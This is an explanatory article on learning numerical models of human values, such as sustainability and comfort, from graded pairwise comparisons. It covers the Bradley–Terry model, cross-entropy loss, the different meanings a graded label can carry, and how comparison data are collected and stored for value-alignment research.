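# Learning values from graded pairwise comparisons

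## Values, entities and pairwise judgements

Learning values from graded pairwise comparisons is a method for building a numerical model of a human value, such as safety or comfort, from many small judgements. An agent, either a person or a computer program, compares two things by answering a question such as "which of these two routes is more sustainable, and by how much?" An algorithm then fits a scoring rule to the answers, and the rule can then score routes that nobody has compared. The method is attractive because nobody has to define each value in advance. It belongs to research on value alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in line with human values.

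The question about sustainability differs from "which route would you take?" A commuter who is late for work may agree that the highway burns less fuel and still drive through the city centre. Her judgement about fuel concerns what sustainability means for car trips, while her choice also depends on how much she cares about sustainability compared with arriving on time. An observer who sees only the choice cannot separate the two, because a driver on the highway may care a great deal about fuel or may wrongly believe that the highway is quicker. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) separate them by giving each pair of options one label for the agent's overall preference and one for each value.

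### The basic terms

An *entity* is anything an agent can compare with regard to a value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) give the examples of a driver, who compares routes, and a government, which may compare the outcomes its policies bring about in society.

A *value label* is the name of a value, such as "comfort", before anyone has defined it for a domain. The same label can have quite different definitions. For Swiss train journeys, the 2025 paper treats a trip as more comfortable if it has fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) treats the slower roads as the comfortable ones in a simulation of car trips on part of Shanghai's street network. In both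 cases the researchers wrote the rule themselves, without asking passengers or drivers about comfort.

A *weak order* is a ranking that allows ties. It must be complete, meaning that for any two entities, either one ranks higher or they tie. It must also be transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Completeness assumes that people can always compare two entities. The 2025 paper acknowledges that human preferences may be incomplete when values are incommensurable, but it adopts weak orders on the grounds that people expect software to be locally coherent.

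An *alignment function* gives each entity a number for how well it realises one value. If $A_v$ is the function for value $v$, then entity $e'$ ranks at least as high as $e$ on that value exactly when $A_v(e) \le A_v(e')$. The numbers contain more information than the ranking, since scores of 1, 2 and 3 put three routes in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 300. The 2025 paper claims that people have such functions inside them, though unknown or hard to elicit. The 2026 paper on single agents offers the more cautious hypothesis that a function can represent the outcomes of human deliberation precisely enough, whatever the reasoning behind them. It leaves testing this hypothesis in real-world scenarios to future work.

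A *grounding* is the meaning of a whole set of values in a domain, with one weak order or alignment function per value. These papers assume that the members of a society largely share a grounding, at least in certain domains, such as medicine. Fairness is a harder case, because it can mean balanced give and take in one context and an equal division of the workload in another.

A *value system* is one agent's overall ordering of the entities, which reflects how much each value matters to that agent. The group computes it as a weighted sum of the alignment scores, with positive weights. Inferring the weights from an agent's behaviour is a separate learning problem. An option's rank depends only on how far it realises each value, so the ordering cannot represent a moral rule that forbids an option outright.

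### Two routes

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate these terms with a made-up choice between two car trips. The first route is short and runs through a congested city centre. The second follows a highway, takes slightly longer and uses much less fuel. The efficiency score falls as travel time rises, and the sustainability score falls as fuel use rises. All the scores are negative, so the better score is the one closer to zero. Efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability to the traveller in this example.

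| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, with efficiency counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| 2, highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

The highway wins because its 0.8 lead in sustainability outweighs its 0.3 deficit in efficiency, which counts as 0.6 because efficiency has double weight. The city route would win only if efficiency weighed more than two and two-thirds times as much as sustainability. In some other models of value systems, an agent consults its values strictly in order of importance, so it would choose the city route without considering fuel.

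The question includes "by how much?" because the traveller's choice depends on the sizes of the gaps in efficiency and sustainability between the two routes. Even with the traveller's exact weights, an observer could not predict the choice if they knew only that route 1 is more efficient and route 2 more sustainable.

The sizes also pose a problem because the totals depend on the units of each scale, as the same paper notes. If the efficiency scores are in hours, restating them in half-hours makes them −3.6 and −4.2, and the same double weight now gives totals of −9.2 for the city route and −9.6 for the highway. The winner has changed, although the roads and the traveller have not. "Efficiency counts double" is therefore incomplete until the units of both scales are fixed.

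### Why comparisons

A programmer could skip the questions and define sustainability as minus the litres of fuel burned. Such a definition takes little effort, covers every possible route, and can be inspected by anyone. It may be adequate for fuel, but for most values the problem is that somebody has to choose the definition. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 articles, observe that guidelines for AI too often describe values in non-specific language. Developers then have to interpret the values themselves, and may interpret them inconsistently across contexts. The Shanghai comfort rule is an example, since many drivers would call the fast road the comfortable one.

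The other alternative is to ask people for absolute scores, say sustainability on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores contain more information than comparisons, because a ranking can be derived from scores but scores can't be recovered from a ranking. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether this makes scoring the better method, in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each experiment had 100 subjects, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers, and the median subject needed 84 seconds instead of 305.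 The researchers' explanation is that people do not compare two things by first scoring each of them.

How far this carries over to values is less clear. The task most like a value judgement, rating product taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, had the smallest gap of the seven experiments (29% against 31%). That task had no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement among the subjects. By contrast, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of taste in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways and agreed more when comparing than when rating (0.795 against 0.697, on a coefficient from 0 to 1). The gap tended to be larger on more subjective dimensions, such as artistic conception. Neither study asked about a moral or social value, so the case for using comparisons to learn values rests partly on analogy.

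Comparisons also take a lot of work. A set of $n$ entities contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 50 paintings make 1,225 pairs. Zhao's team used half of the possible pairs and still collected 45,900 comparisons, against 3,750 ratings, though the advantage in agreement remained when they equalised the number of judgements. Many pairs also add little information. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) give the example of an evaluator who carefully compares two candidates that turn out to be the worst, which does almost nothing to identify the best. They recommend starting with ratings, which take less work, and later using comparisons among the contenders.

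Another problem is that a comparison can show that one route is more sustainable than another without showing whether either is sustainable at all. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by anchoring their comparison-based ranking to a five-point scale, using the ratings on which their experts agreed most closely.

A plain comparison also gives only one bit of information. Asking for the degree recovers some of the lost information, but it partly brings back the original problem, because one person may answer "much more sustainable" where another would answer "somewhat more".

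AI judges show a similar pattern. In the experiments of *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), different AI judges agreed on the direction of 87.7% of pairs when they compared pieces of advice directly, and of 74.6% when they scored each piece separately. Those figures concern two particular traits of the advice, and separate scores held up better for overall quality. But in direct comparison, a difference that should not matter can decide the answer. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one AI judge of recorded speech hardly changed its separate scores when the experimenters added a second of silence to each end of a clip, yet it almost always rejected the padded clip when comparing the two versions directly.

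### From answers to scores

Once the answers are in, each one consists of a pair of entities and a label $y$ between 0 and 1. A label near 1 strongly favours the first entity, a label near 0 strongly favours the second, and 0.5 favours neither. The usual bridge from such labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. In its original use it gives the chance $p$ that a judge prefers entity $e$ to entity $e'$:

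$$p(e, e') = \frac{\exp A(e)}{\exp A(e) + \exp A(e')} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(A(e) - A(e'))\big)}$$

The formula's output depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 0.8 gives 0.69, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the output unchanged, which is the missing anchor described earlier. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep the formula but interpret its output as a degree of preference instead of a probability.

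To fit the scores, an algorithm needs a measure of how badly the model's $p$ misses the label $y$. The standard measure is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\big[\, y \log p + (1 - y) \log (1 - p) \,\big]$$

In the papers on value systems a neural network computes the scores from features of the entities, such as travel time and fuel use, and training adjusts the network until the average loss over all pairs is as small as possible. (The 2025 paper contains a misprint at this point, with $\log p$ where $\log(1-p)$ should stand. Taken literally, the two terms would then add up to $-\log p$ and the label would have no influence at all. The 2026 paper on single agents has the correct form.)

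For the two routes, the highway leads on sustainability by −1.2 − (−2.0) = 0.8, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a label of 0.69 with the highway as the first entity. The table below gives the loss for four candidate models, using natural logarithms. The last column gives the loss if the agent answered only "the highway", which makes the label 1.

| Highway's lead in the model | $p$ | Loss if $y$ = 0.69 | Loss if $y$ = 1 |
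|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 0.923 | 1.171 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.619 | 0.371 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.964 | 0.051 |

With the graded label, the loss is lowest when $p$ equals $y$, which happens when the model has the right gap of 0.8. The loss there is still 0.619, so a loss above zero does not by itself indicate a mistake. The model in the bottom row favours the correct route by too much, yet its loss is slightly higher than that of a model that mildly favours the wrong route. With the plain label, the same model has the lowest loss of the four, and widening its gap would lower the loss further. A single plain label therefore gives no information about when to stop widening the gap, whereas a graded label does if the agent's 0.69 can be trusted.

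### Where the method comes from

Paired comparisons have been used to measure a social value since 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone reported the answers of 266 University of Chicago students in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. The students went through all 171 pairs from a list of 19 offences and underlined the more serious offence in each pair. If they found two offences equally serious, they had to underline one anyway, even as a guess. Thurstone didn't ask how much more serious one offence was than another, but inferred it from the shares of votes. If 90% of judges call A worse than B, and 55% call B worse than C, then A and B must be further apart on the scale of seriousness than B and C.

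Thurstone's formula used the normal curve, where Bradley and Terry later used the logistic one. It fitted the students' answers well. For example, he calculated from the scale that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. The scale could also contradict a direct comparison. When the students compared the two gravest offences, 56% put homicide above rape, but rape ranked higher once Thurstone included the comparisons with all the other offences. He thought the discrepancy might simply be due to unreliable data. Thurstone derived the degree of difference between offences from how much the students disagreed with each other, whereas a graded label takes the degree from one agent's single answer.

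In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that maximize a numerical reward. Machine learning researchers took up pairwise comparison because for many tasks nobody knows how to write this reward down. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer instead compares pairs of trajectory segments, which are short sequences of what the program observed and did, and the program learns a reward function from the answers. The people in these experiments watched brief video clips and chose left, right or equal. In some domains they found comparing easier than scoring. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the three options with any number from 0 to 1, such as 0.87, and fitted the reward with a cross-entropy loss. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn a separate reward function for each named value, whereas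 the earlier work learned a single one for whatever the overseer preferred.

The interest in named values comes from research on *value inference*, which Enrico Liscio and colleagues divide into three steps in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023). Value identification finds the values that are relevant in a context. Value system estimation works out how each person prioritises them, and aggregation combines the individual priorities into one or more value systems for the society. Context matters at every step. For example, someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. Researchers traditionally use questionnaires to estimate priorities, but Liscio's team doubts this method because direct questions about values often draw incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match how people behave.

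None of the three steps settles what a value means in a given domain. A survey can establish that a traveller puts sustainability first without establishing which of two roads is the sustainable one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues identify this gap and call their work on it *value learning*. Their method starts with a finished list of value labels and uses comparisons on each label to learn the grounding that any estimate of priorities needs.

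## What the number in a graded label means

The cross-entropy loss accepts any label between 0 and 1 and treats it the same way whatever the agent meant by it. A driver who answers 0.8 may mean that the highway burns far less fuel, or only that she is fairly sure it burns less. The fitted scores describe fuel use if she meant the amount, but they partly describe how much she knew about the two roads if she meant her certainty.

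### Label formats

The simplest format allows only three labels: 1, 0.5 and 0. Apart from the middle one, it records only direction.

Ordered words let a label show how much better one answer is than another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an experiment on how AI assistants should use what they remember about a person, participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or choose "about the same". Other schemes have no middle option. Annotators for Llama 3, Meta's language model, had four grades of "better", as Liu, Pan and colleagues describe in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024).

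A programmer who uses such words as numerical labels has to choose the numbers. The obvious choice for five words is 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which assumes equal steps between the words, although no participant said the steps were equal. These labels don't correspond to equal steps in the score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula either, since 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 1.10 and 1 to an infinite gap.

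People can also show degree without words or numbers. In the "deck of cards" method, a person ranks the items and puts blank cards between neighbours, with more cards for a bigger gap. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) estimates from the data how much each extra card adds to the gap, so the second card may add less than the first.

The third format allows any number from 0 to 1. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares people's preferences for text and for speech, recommends keeping continuous ratings where possible because they record how strong a preference is. But giving a rating to two decimal places does not make it precise. In the same study, it took three or four raters per item to reach moderate reliability and about nine to reach good reliability.

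### Four readings of 0.8

A label of 0.8 can be a chance, meaning that if the agent answered the same question many times, she would pick the first entity 80% of the time. It can be a size, which is a position on a scale from "the second is far better" to "the first is far better". It can be a confidence, meaning that the agent thinks it 80% likely that the first entity is better. Or it can be a share, meaning that 80 people out of 100 would pick the first entity. For each pair of readings, the table gives a case in which the two differ.

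| Readings | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance and size | A fuel gauge shows a driver that the highway saves a spoonful of petrol | She picks the highway every time, but the difference is tiny |
| Chance and confidence | A driver has one weak reason to think the highway burns less, and nothing else to go on | She picks the highway every time, but is only 60% sure |
| Chance and share | Eight drivers in ten always pick the highway and two never do | The share is 0.8, but each driver's own chance is 1 or 0 |
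| Size and confidence | A reliable timetable shows that one train arrives a minute earlier | The passenger is certain which trip is more efficient, but the difference is small |
| Size and share | Half of a team finds an equal split of the work far fairer than balanced give and take, and half finds the opposite | The share is 0.5, but everyone sees a large difference |
| Confidence and share | Every driver guesses that the highway burns less, each with 60% confidence | The share is 1, but nobody is sure |

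In practice the readings often rise and fall together, which makes them easy to confuse. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first answered "much better", and 58.6% when they had answered "slightly better". The stated size of a preference therefore somewhat predicted the chance of making the same choice again, though the sample is small. The researchers found the "slightly better" answers so inconsistent that they tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

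The stated size of a preference also predicts how many people agree with it. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, examined HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons of AI answers with strengths from 1 to 3. They held out one annotator at a time and kept only the cases in which all the others favoured the same answer. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength was at most 1.5, and 100% of the time when it was higher. Keeping only unanimous cases raises both figures. The researchers also warn that the test does not show that the steps between strengths are equal, or that strength is a calibrated measure of confidence.

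The Bradley–Terry model computes the chance of a choice from the gap between two scores, so it assumes that a larger improvement is chosen more often. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object to this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with two examples. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. The model assigns the two improvements the same size because people choose them equally often.

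The mathematics of noisy choice leads to the same problem. If an agent's answers contain noise of scale $q$, the chance of choosing $e$ over $e'$ is

$$p(e, e') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(A(e) - A(e'))/q\big)}$$

A gap of 1 with noise of 1 and a gap of 10 with noise of 10 both give a choice probability of 0.73. Khorasani and colleagues point out that choices show only the size of the gap relative to the noise.

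The share reading is hard to apply because annotators have to guess the share. Liu and colleagues, for example, define "slightly better" as meaning that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports that most data sets have too few raters per item to measure such a percentage, and instead uses labels from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with up to ten per prompt. But ten labels from one model show how much that model's answers vary, which fits the chance reading, with the model as the agent.

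### The label as a measure of difference

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adopt the size reading in their 2026 paper on single agents. They treat the Bradley–Terry expression as a fixed rule for converting a difference in alignment into a label, with no chance involved, so an agent who sees the same difference twice should give the same label both times.

The number in a label is treated as the size of the gap between two options because the model of a value system is a weighted sum, which needs the sizes of the gaps as well as the order. Treating the number as the chance that someone prefers one option would also suit experts badly. The size of a gap would then have to come from how often people's answers differ, but an expert who can always tell which road burns less fuel always gives the same answer. Her label would be 1 for every such pair, whether the saving was a spoonful of fuel or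 a tankful.

In the two-route example, the city route leads by 0.3 on efficiency and trails by 0.8 on sustainability. With the city route as the first entity, the labels are

$$y_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3}} = 0.574, \qquad y_{\text{sus}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.8}} = 0.310$$

The inverse formula, $\log\big(y/(1-y)\big)$, recovers the gaps of 0.3 and −0.8 from these labels. With these gaps, the traveller's double weight on efficiency still makes the highway the better choice.

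A coarser format would lose this trade-off. On the five evenly spaced levels, 0.574 rounds to 0.5 and 0.310 rounds to 0.25, so the efficiency gap disappears and the sustainability gap grows to −1.10. The highway still wins, but now it would win no matter how much the traveller cared about efficiency.

Under the deterministic reading, the agent has to know the unit, because changing the unit changes the label. Restating the efficiency scores in half-hours, for instance, would raise that label from 0.574 to 0.646. Similarly, a driver can't work out from the idea of sustainability that the highway's lead should be 0.69 and not 0.6 or 0.9. The paper's experiments avoid this difficulty because a program computed every label from the scores that the algorithm then had to recover. They show that the algorithm can use such labels, but not that people can supply them. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues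 worked with real data on train passengers in 2025, they used only the direction of each preference.

### Turning ratings into labels

The 2026 paper suggests a fallback in case such precise labels are not available. People could rate each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some maximum, and the formula could use these ratings in place of the alignment scores.

Suppose someone rates two trips 4 and 3 out of 5. The difference is 1, so the label is 0.731. Out of 10, she might give them 8 and 6, which makes the label 0.881. With 80 and 60 out of 100, the label is 0.999999998. Her opinion of the trips is the same each time, but the label changes with the length of the scale.

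Dividing the ratings by a constant would fix this, but somebody has to choose the constant. An error that stretches every value equally doesn't affect the final ranking, since it multiplies every overall lead by the same factor. Stretching some values more than others can change the ranking. For example, if people rate efficiency out of 5 and sustainability out of 10, the sustainability gaps come out about twice as large, which cancels out the traveller's double weight on efficiency.

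Whole-number ratings are also coarse. A five-point scale can produce only nine labels: 0.5, 0.731, 0.881, 0.953, 0.982 and one minus each of the last four. The efficiency label of 0.574 is not among them. A person who sees a small difference between the routes has to rate them the same or a full point apart, so a gap of 0.3 is recorded as either 0 or 1 point.

The fallback also reintroduces separate scoring, which earlier experiments found less accurate than direct comparison. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found a large difference in the same direction. Human annotators judged outputs that the researchers had deliberately made better or worse. Comparisons recovered the intended order with a rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for rubric scoring, and took a median of 1.92 minutes instead of 4.73. The gap in win rate, another measure, was much smaller (0.669 against 0.542). A rubric adds up points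 for many criteria, so a single rating for comfort might do better. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also need less from the ratings than a rubric does, because the two ratings in a pair only have to be right relative to each other.

### Labels near 0 and 1

The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so large differences all produce nearly the same label. The last column below shows the gap an algorithm would infer if a person reported the correct label to two decimals.

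| True gap | Exact label | Reported label | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 1.00 | infinite |

No person could reliably distinguish 0.99995 from 0.9999 when reporting a label. With labels rounded to two decimals, every gap above about 5.3 becomes 1.00. Small labeling errors also matter more near 0 and 1. Moving a label from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the inferred gap by 0.04, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70.

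Large gaps are likely between long trajectories, because a trajectory's score is the sum of the scores of its steps. In one of the 2026 simulations, which concerns firefighters in a burning high-rise, each trajectory has 50 actions and each action scores between −1 and 1 on a value, so two trajectories could in principle differ by 100. A computer can store the resulting labels to many decimals, but a person comparing two such trajectories would probably reach the end of the rating scale, and the largest differences would be lost.

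### Which differences can be compared

Measurement theory distinguishes three levels of information. *Ordinal* information gives only the order. *Interval* information also makes differences comparable, although the zero point is arbitrary. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. *Ratio* information has a true zero, as length does, so "twice as long" makes sense.

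On the size reading, graded comparisons are meant to give interval information about the entities. They might show that route A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C, but not that A is twice as sustainable as B. The agent doesn't have to state amounts, because consistently ranking the differences is enough, under reasonable assumptions, to determine the scores up to the choice of zero and unit. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed this in 1955, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on their result.

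For any one person, a given label must stand for the same difference in every pair and on every day. This can be tested by checking that the differences add up. If A leads B by 0.3 and B leads C by 0.5, then A must lead C by 0.8, so labels of 0.574 and 0.622 require a third label of 0.690. Computed labels pass this test by construction, but a person's labels may fail it. The person's answers must also reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether an answer stays the same over time and under equivalent wordings, whether it predicts actual choices, and whether it fits the person's related attitudes.

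One rater's 0.9 may mean the same as another's 0.7. *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling such raters confuses their use of the scale with their preferences, and that the resulting model fits an average rater who may not exist. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's answers by that person's standard deviation. This removes differences in scale use, but also real differences between someone who saw mostly small gaps and someone who saw mostly large ones. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking the strength of each answer only against the same person's other answers, though this leaves answer strengths from different people unconnected.

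Even when agents are perfectly consistent, their labels on separate values can't supply an exchange rate between those values unless the agents use the same unit for all of them. A label of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of 1.39 for both comfort and efficiency, but the first difference is in units of comfort and the second is in units of efficiency. An agent may call a trip "much more comfortable" relative to the range of trips she usually takes, and that range need not match her range for travel time. In the Shanghai simulation, the researchers set the exchange rate themselves by dividing each kind of cost by that of the highest-cost path.

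### The case for asking "by how much"

Researchers call feedback *ordinal* if it gives only direction and *cardinal* if it gives amounts. Although the amounts are hard to interpret, Whitfill and Slocum argue for cardinal feedback, based on a theorem about training language models. Under this theorem, no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can output the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

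The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts (questions from users). Model 1 gives the better answer to one prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the other. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more, so one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Their ordinal data are identical, so any algorithm using only these data picks the same model for both developers and is wrong for one of them. The two-route example has the same structure, with efficiency and sustainability in place of the prompts.

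The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often ordinal methods go wrong. It also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In the example from the proof, a single ungraded answer to "which model do you prefer overall?" would show which model is preferred. Value system learning has such information, because agents also choose between whole routes. Enough choices between routes with varied gaps would narrow down the trade-off even without degrees.

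Whitfill and Slocum collected amounts using willingness to pay, a standard method in economics. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, compared pairs of AI answers. For each pair, they stated the most they would be happy to spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. No money changed hands. Some labellers instead expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement. The data set has more than 25,000 judgements. Training then uses squared error to make the difference between the two answers' scores match the stated amount. This avoids saturation because an amount of money has no upper limit.

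In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. The method that used the amount of each preference selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that uses only the direction. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method that used amounts selected the preferred model 91.7% of the time, and DPO 33.3%. Using amounts clearly helped, but direction alone was enough in most cases.

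With full training on the human data, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% with amounts, 51.1% without). The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when the researchers weighted the cases by willingness to pay. DPO, the method without amounts, did better on matters of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a test against the older model GPT-4, using amounts raised the win rate from 3.8% to 5.9%. In a further experiment, using amounts raised the average reward by 50%, but those amounts were exact differences supplied by another AI model, so the result is weak evidence about human answers.

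### Noise, calibration and effort

The traditional objection is that people are bad at giving amounts. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) calls the process error-prone and cognitively burdensome. Whitfill and Slocum answer the concern about effort fairly well, since their labellers estimated that stating an amount took only 6–10% longer. The evidence on noise is weaker. Agreement between labellers was about 67% on a small shared set. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on directions, so the amounts were not pure noise, but the comparison favours the first model because only that model was trained to predict amounts.

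Money does not fully solve calibration either. The theory assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever else happens, and comparisons between people must also account for differences in wealth. A more serious problem for learning what a value means is that willingness to pay depends on both how much more sustainable a route is and how much the person cares about sustainability. A driver who doesn't care about the climate would pay nothing for the highway's fuel saving, even if she could see that it was large. The method would therefore measure her overall preference better than her judgement on a single value.

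Kaufmann's team tested stated strength against other signals on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers and marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these marks improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair improved it by 3.0 points. Using response time, which often tracks strength in psychological experiments, did not improve it. The comparison puts stated strength at some disadvantage, because two grades contain little information. Still, it suggests that asking several people which answer they prefer can be more useful than asking one person how strongly they prefer it.

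The same team found that ordinary Bradley–Terry training learns some information about the size of score gaps without any labels for size. In simulations with known true scores, the learned gaps correlated with the true ones. A smooth model gives similar entities similar scores, so comparisons with many neighbours limit how large a gap can be. Adding simulated response times improved the learned gaps further, and the method then needed 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of plain training.

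Other researchers accept losing information about how much better one option is than another, and try to limit the damage. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) agrees that comparisons cannot always identify the best option, but argues that they may still lead to a good one. Researchers in this tradition calculate the *distortion*, the worst-case loss of welfare from knowing only the order. *GOPO* (2026) uses only the ranking of the rewards when it trains a language model, so it does not rely on their magnitudes being accurate.

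*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) falls between the two camps. It keeps grades such as "slightly better" but treats them as ordered categories, and it learns the boundaries between them instead of assuming equal steps. On unseen comparisons, its predictions were within one grade of the human answer about 85% of the time. This measure is lenient, because a prediction of "about the same" would count as correct when the person had answered "slightly better".

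## How judgements are collected and stored for each value

A label such as 0.8 can only be used if it is stored with a record of who gave it, which two entities it compares and which value the question named. How researchers organise these records affects how many questions each agent has to answer and which mistakes anyone can find later.

### Separate sets and shared rows

In their 2025 paper on train passengers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep a separate set of comparisons for each agent and each value, plus one set per agent for overall preference. The table shows how this might look for two invented commuters and four routes, A to D. As before, 1 means the agent favours the first route, 0 the second and 0.5 neither.

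| Agent | Question | Pairs and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Efficiency | A–B: 1, B–C: 0 |
| Ana | Sustainability | A–D: 0 |
| Ana | Overall | B–D: 1, A–C: 0 |
| Ben | Efficiency | C–D: 0.5 |
| Ben | Sustainability | A–B: 0, C–D: 1 |
| Ben | Overall | A–D: 1 |

Ana and Ben see different pairs, and Ana sees different pairs for efficiency than for sustainability. In their 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead ask the same agent every question about a pair and store the answers in one row.

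| Agent | Pair | Efficiency | Sustainability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A–B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | C–D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | A–B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Shared rows make it easy to compare people's choices with their value labels. Ana and Ben agree that A is more efficient than B and that B is more sustainable, yet they choose differently. They must differ either in their priorities or in how large they think the two gaps are, which these labels do not record. In her second row, Ana thinks C is better than D on both values but still prefers D, a choice that no positive weights can produce. Either one of her labels is a mistake, or she cares about something missing from the list of values, such as the scenery. With separate sets, this might go unnoticed, because no pair needs more than one label.

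Separate sets are more flexible because a researcher can pick pairs that suit each value, and a commuter who knows nothing about fuel can answer fewer questions on sustainability. Researchers can also build the overall sets from existing records of people's choices, as they did for the train passengers, whose value labels they computed by rule. Unequal numbers of answers barely distort the measures of fit in these papers, which average within each agent first, so an agent with three answers counts as much as one with 300. But each agent needs at least one answer per value, or the formula divides by zero.

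Both papers store only the direction of each judgement, but a graded label could be stored in the same place. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) allows any number from 0 to 1 as a label. It also proposes a third layout, but provides no data. In this layout, domain experts label each pair on every value, while ordinary agents give only their overall preference and the context, such as a business or leisure trip.

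The next table compares the workload for three values and 50 agents, if the researcher wants 100 labels for each question.

| Layout | Answers per agent | Pairs each agent reads | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets | 400 | up to 400 | 20,000 |
| Shared rows | 400 | 100 | 20,000 |
| One expert for the values | 100 | 100 | 5,300 |

Shared rows reduce the amount of reading, which matters when the entities are long texts or sequences of 50 actions. The expert layout reduces it far more, because 300 expert answers replace 15,000 answers from agents.

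### Experts or everyone

The expert layout only works if the agents mean the same thing by each value as the expert does. Suppose an expert considers slow roads comfortable, but a driver finds fast roads comfortable and takes them for that reason. An algorithm that relies on the expert's labels will wrongly infer that she hardly cares about comfort. It cannot detect this error, because nobody asked her which roads she finds comfortable.

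When every agent labels every value, the disagreement is visible in the data, because no single scoring rule for comfort can reproduce everyone's answers and the fit gets worse. Being able to see disagreement is a good reason to ask everyone about values such as comfort or fairness. For fuel use, an expert is probably the better source, since most drivers have never measured how much fuel they use on each road. One compromise is to take most labels from an expert and ask each agent a few questions per value as a check. Ten questions on each of three values would add 1,500 answers to the 5,300 above.

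### Behaviour and comparisons

In their 2026 paper on single agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assign the values to experts, but they infer the agent's priorities from the routes it takes instead of questioning it. They use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Records of behaviour, or *demonstrations*, are often easy to collect, since a navigation app can log thousands of trips without questioning drivers. Each demonstration also implies many comparisons. A driver who picks one of 50 routes has ranked it at least as high as each of the other 49, if she knew about them and chose rationally.

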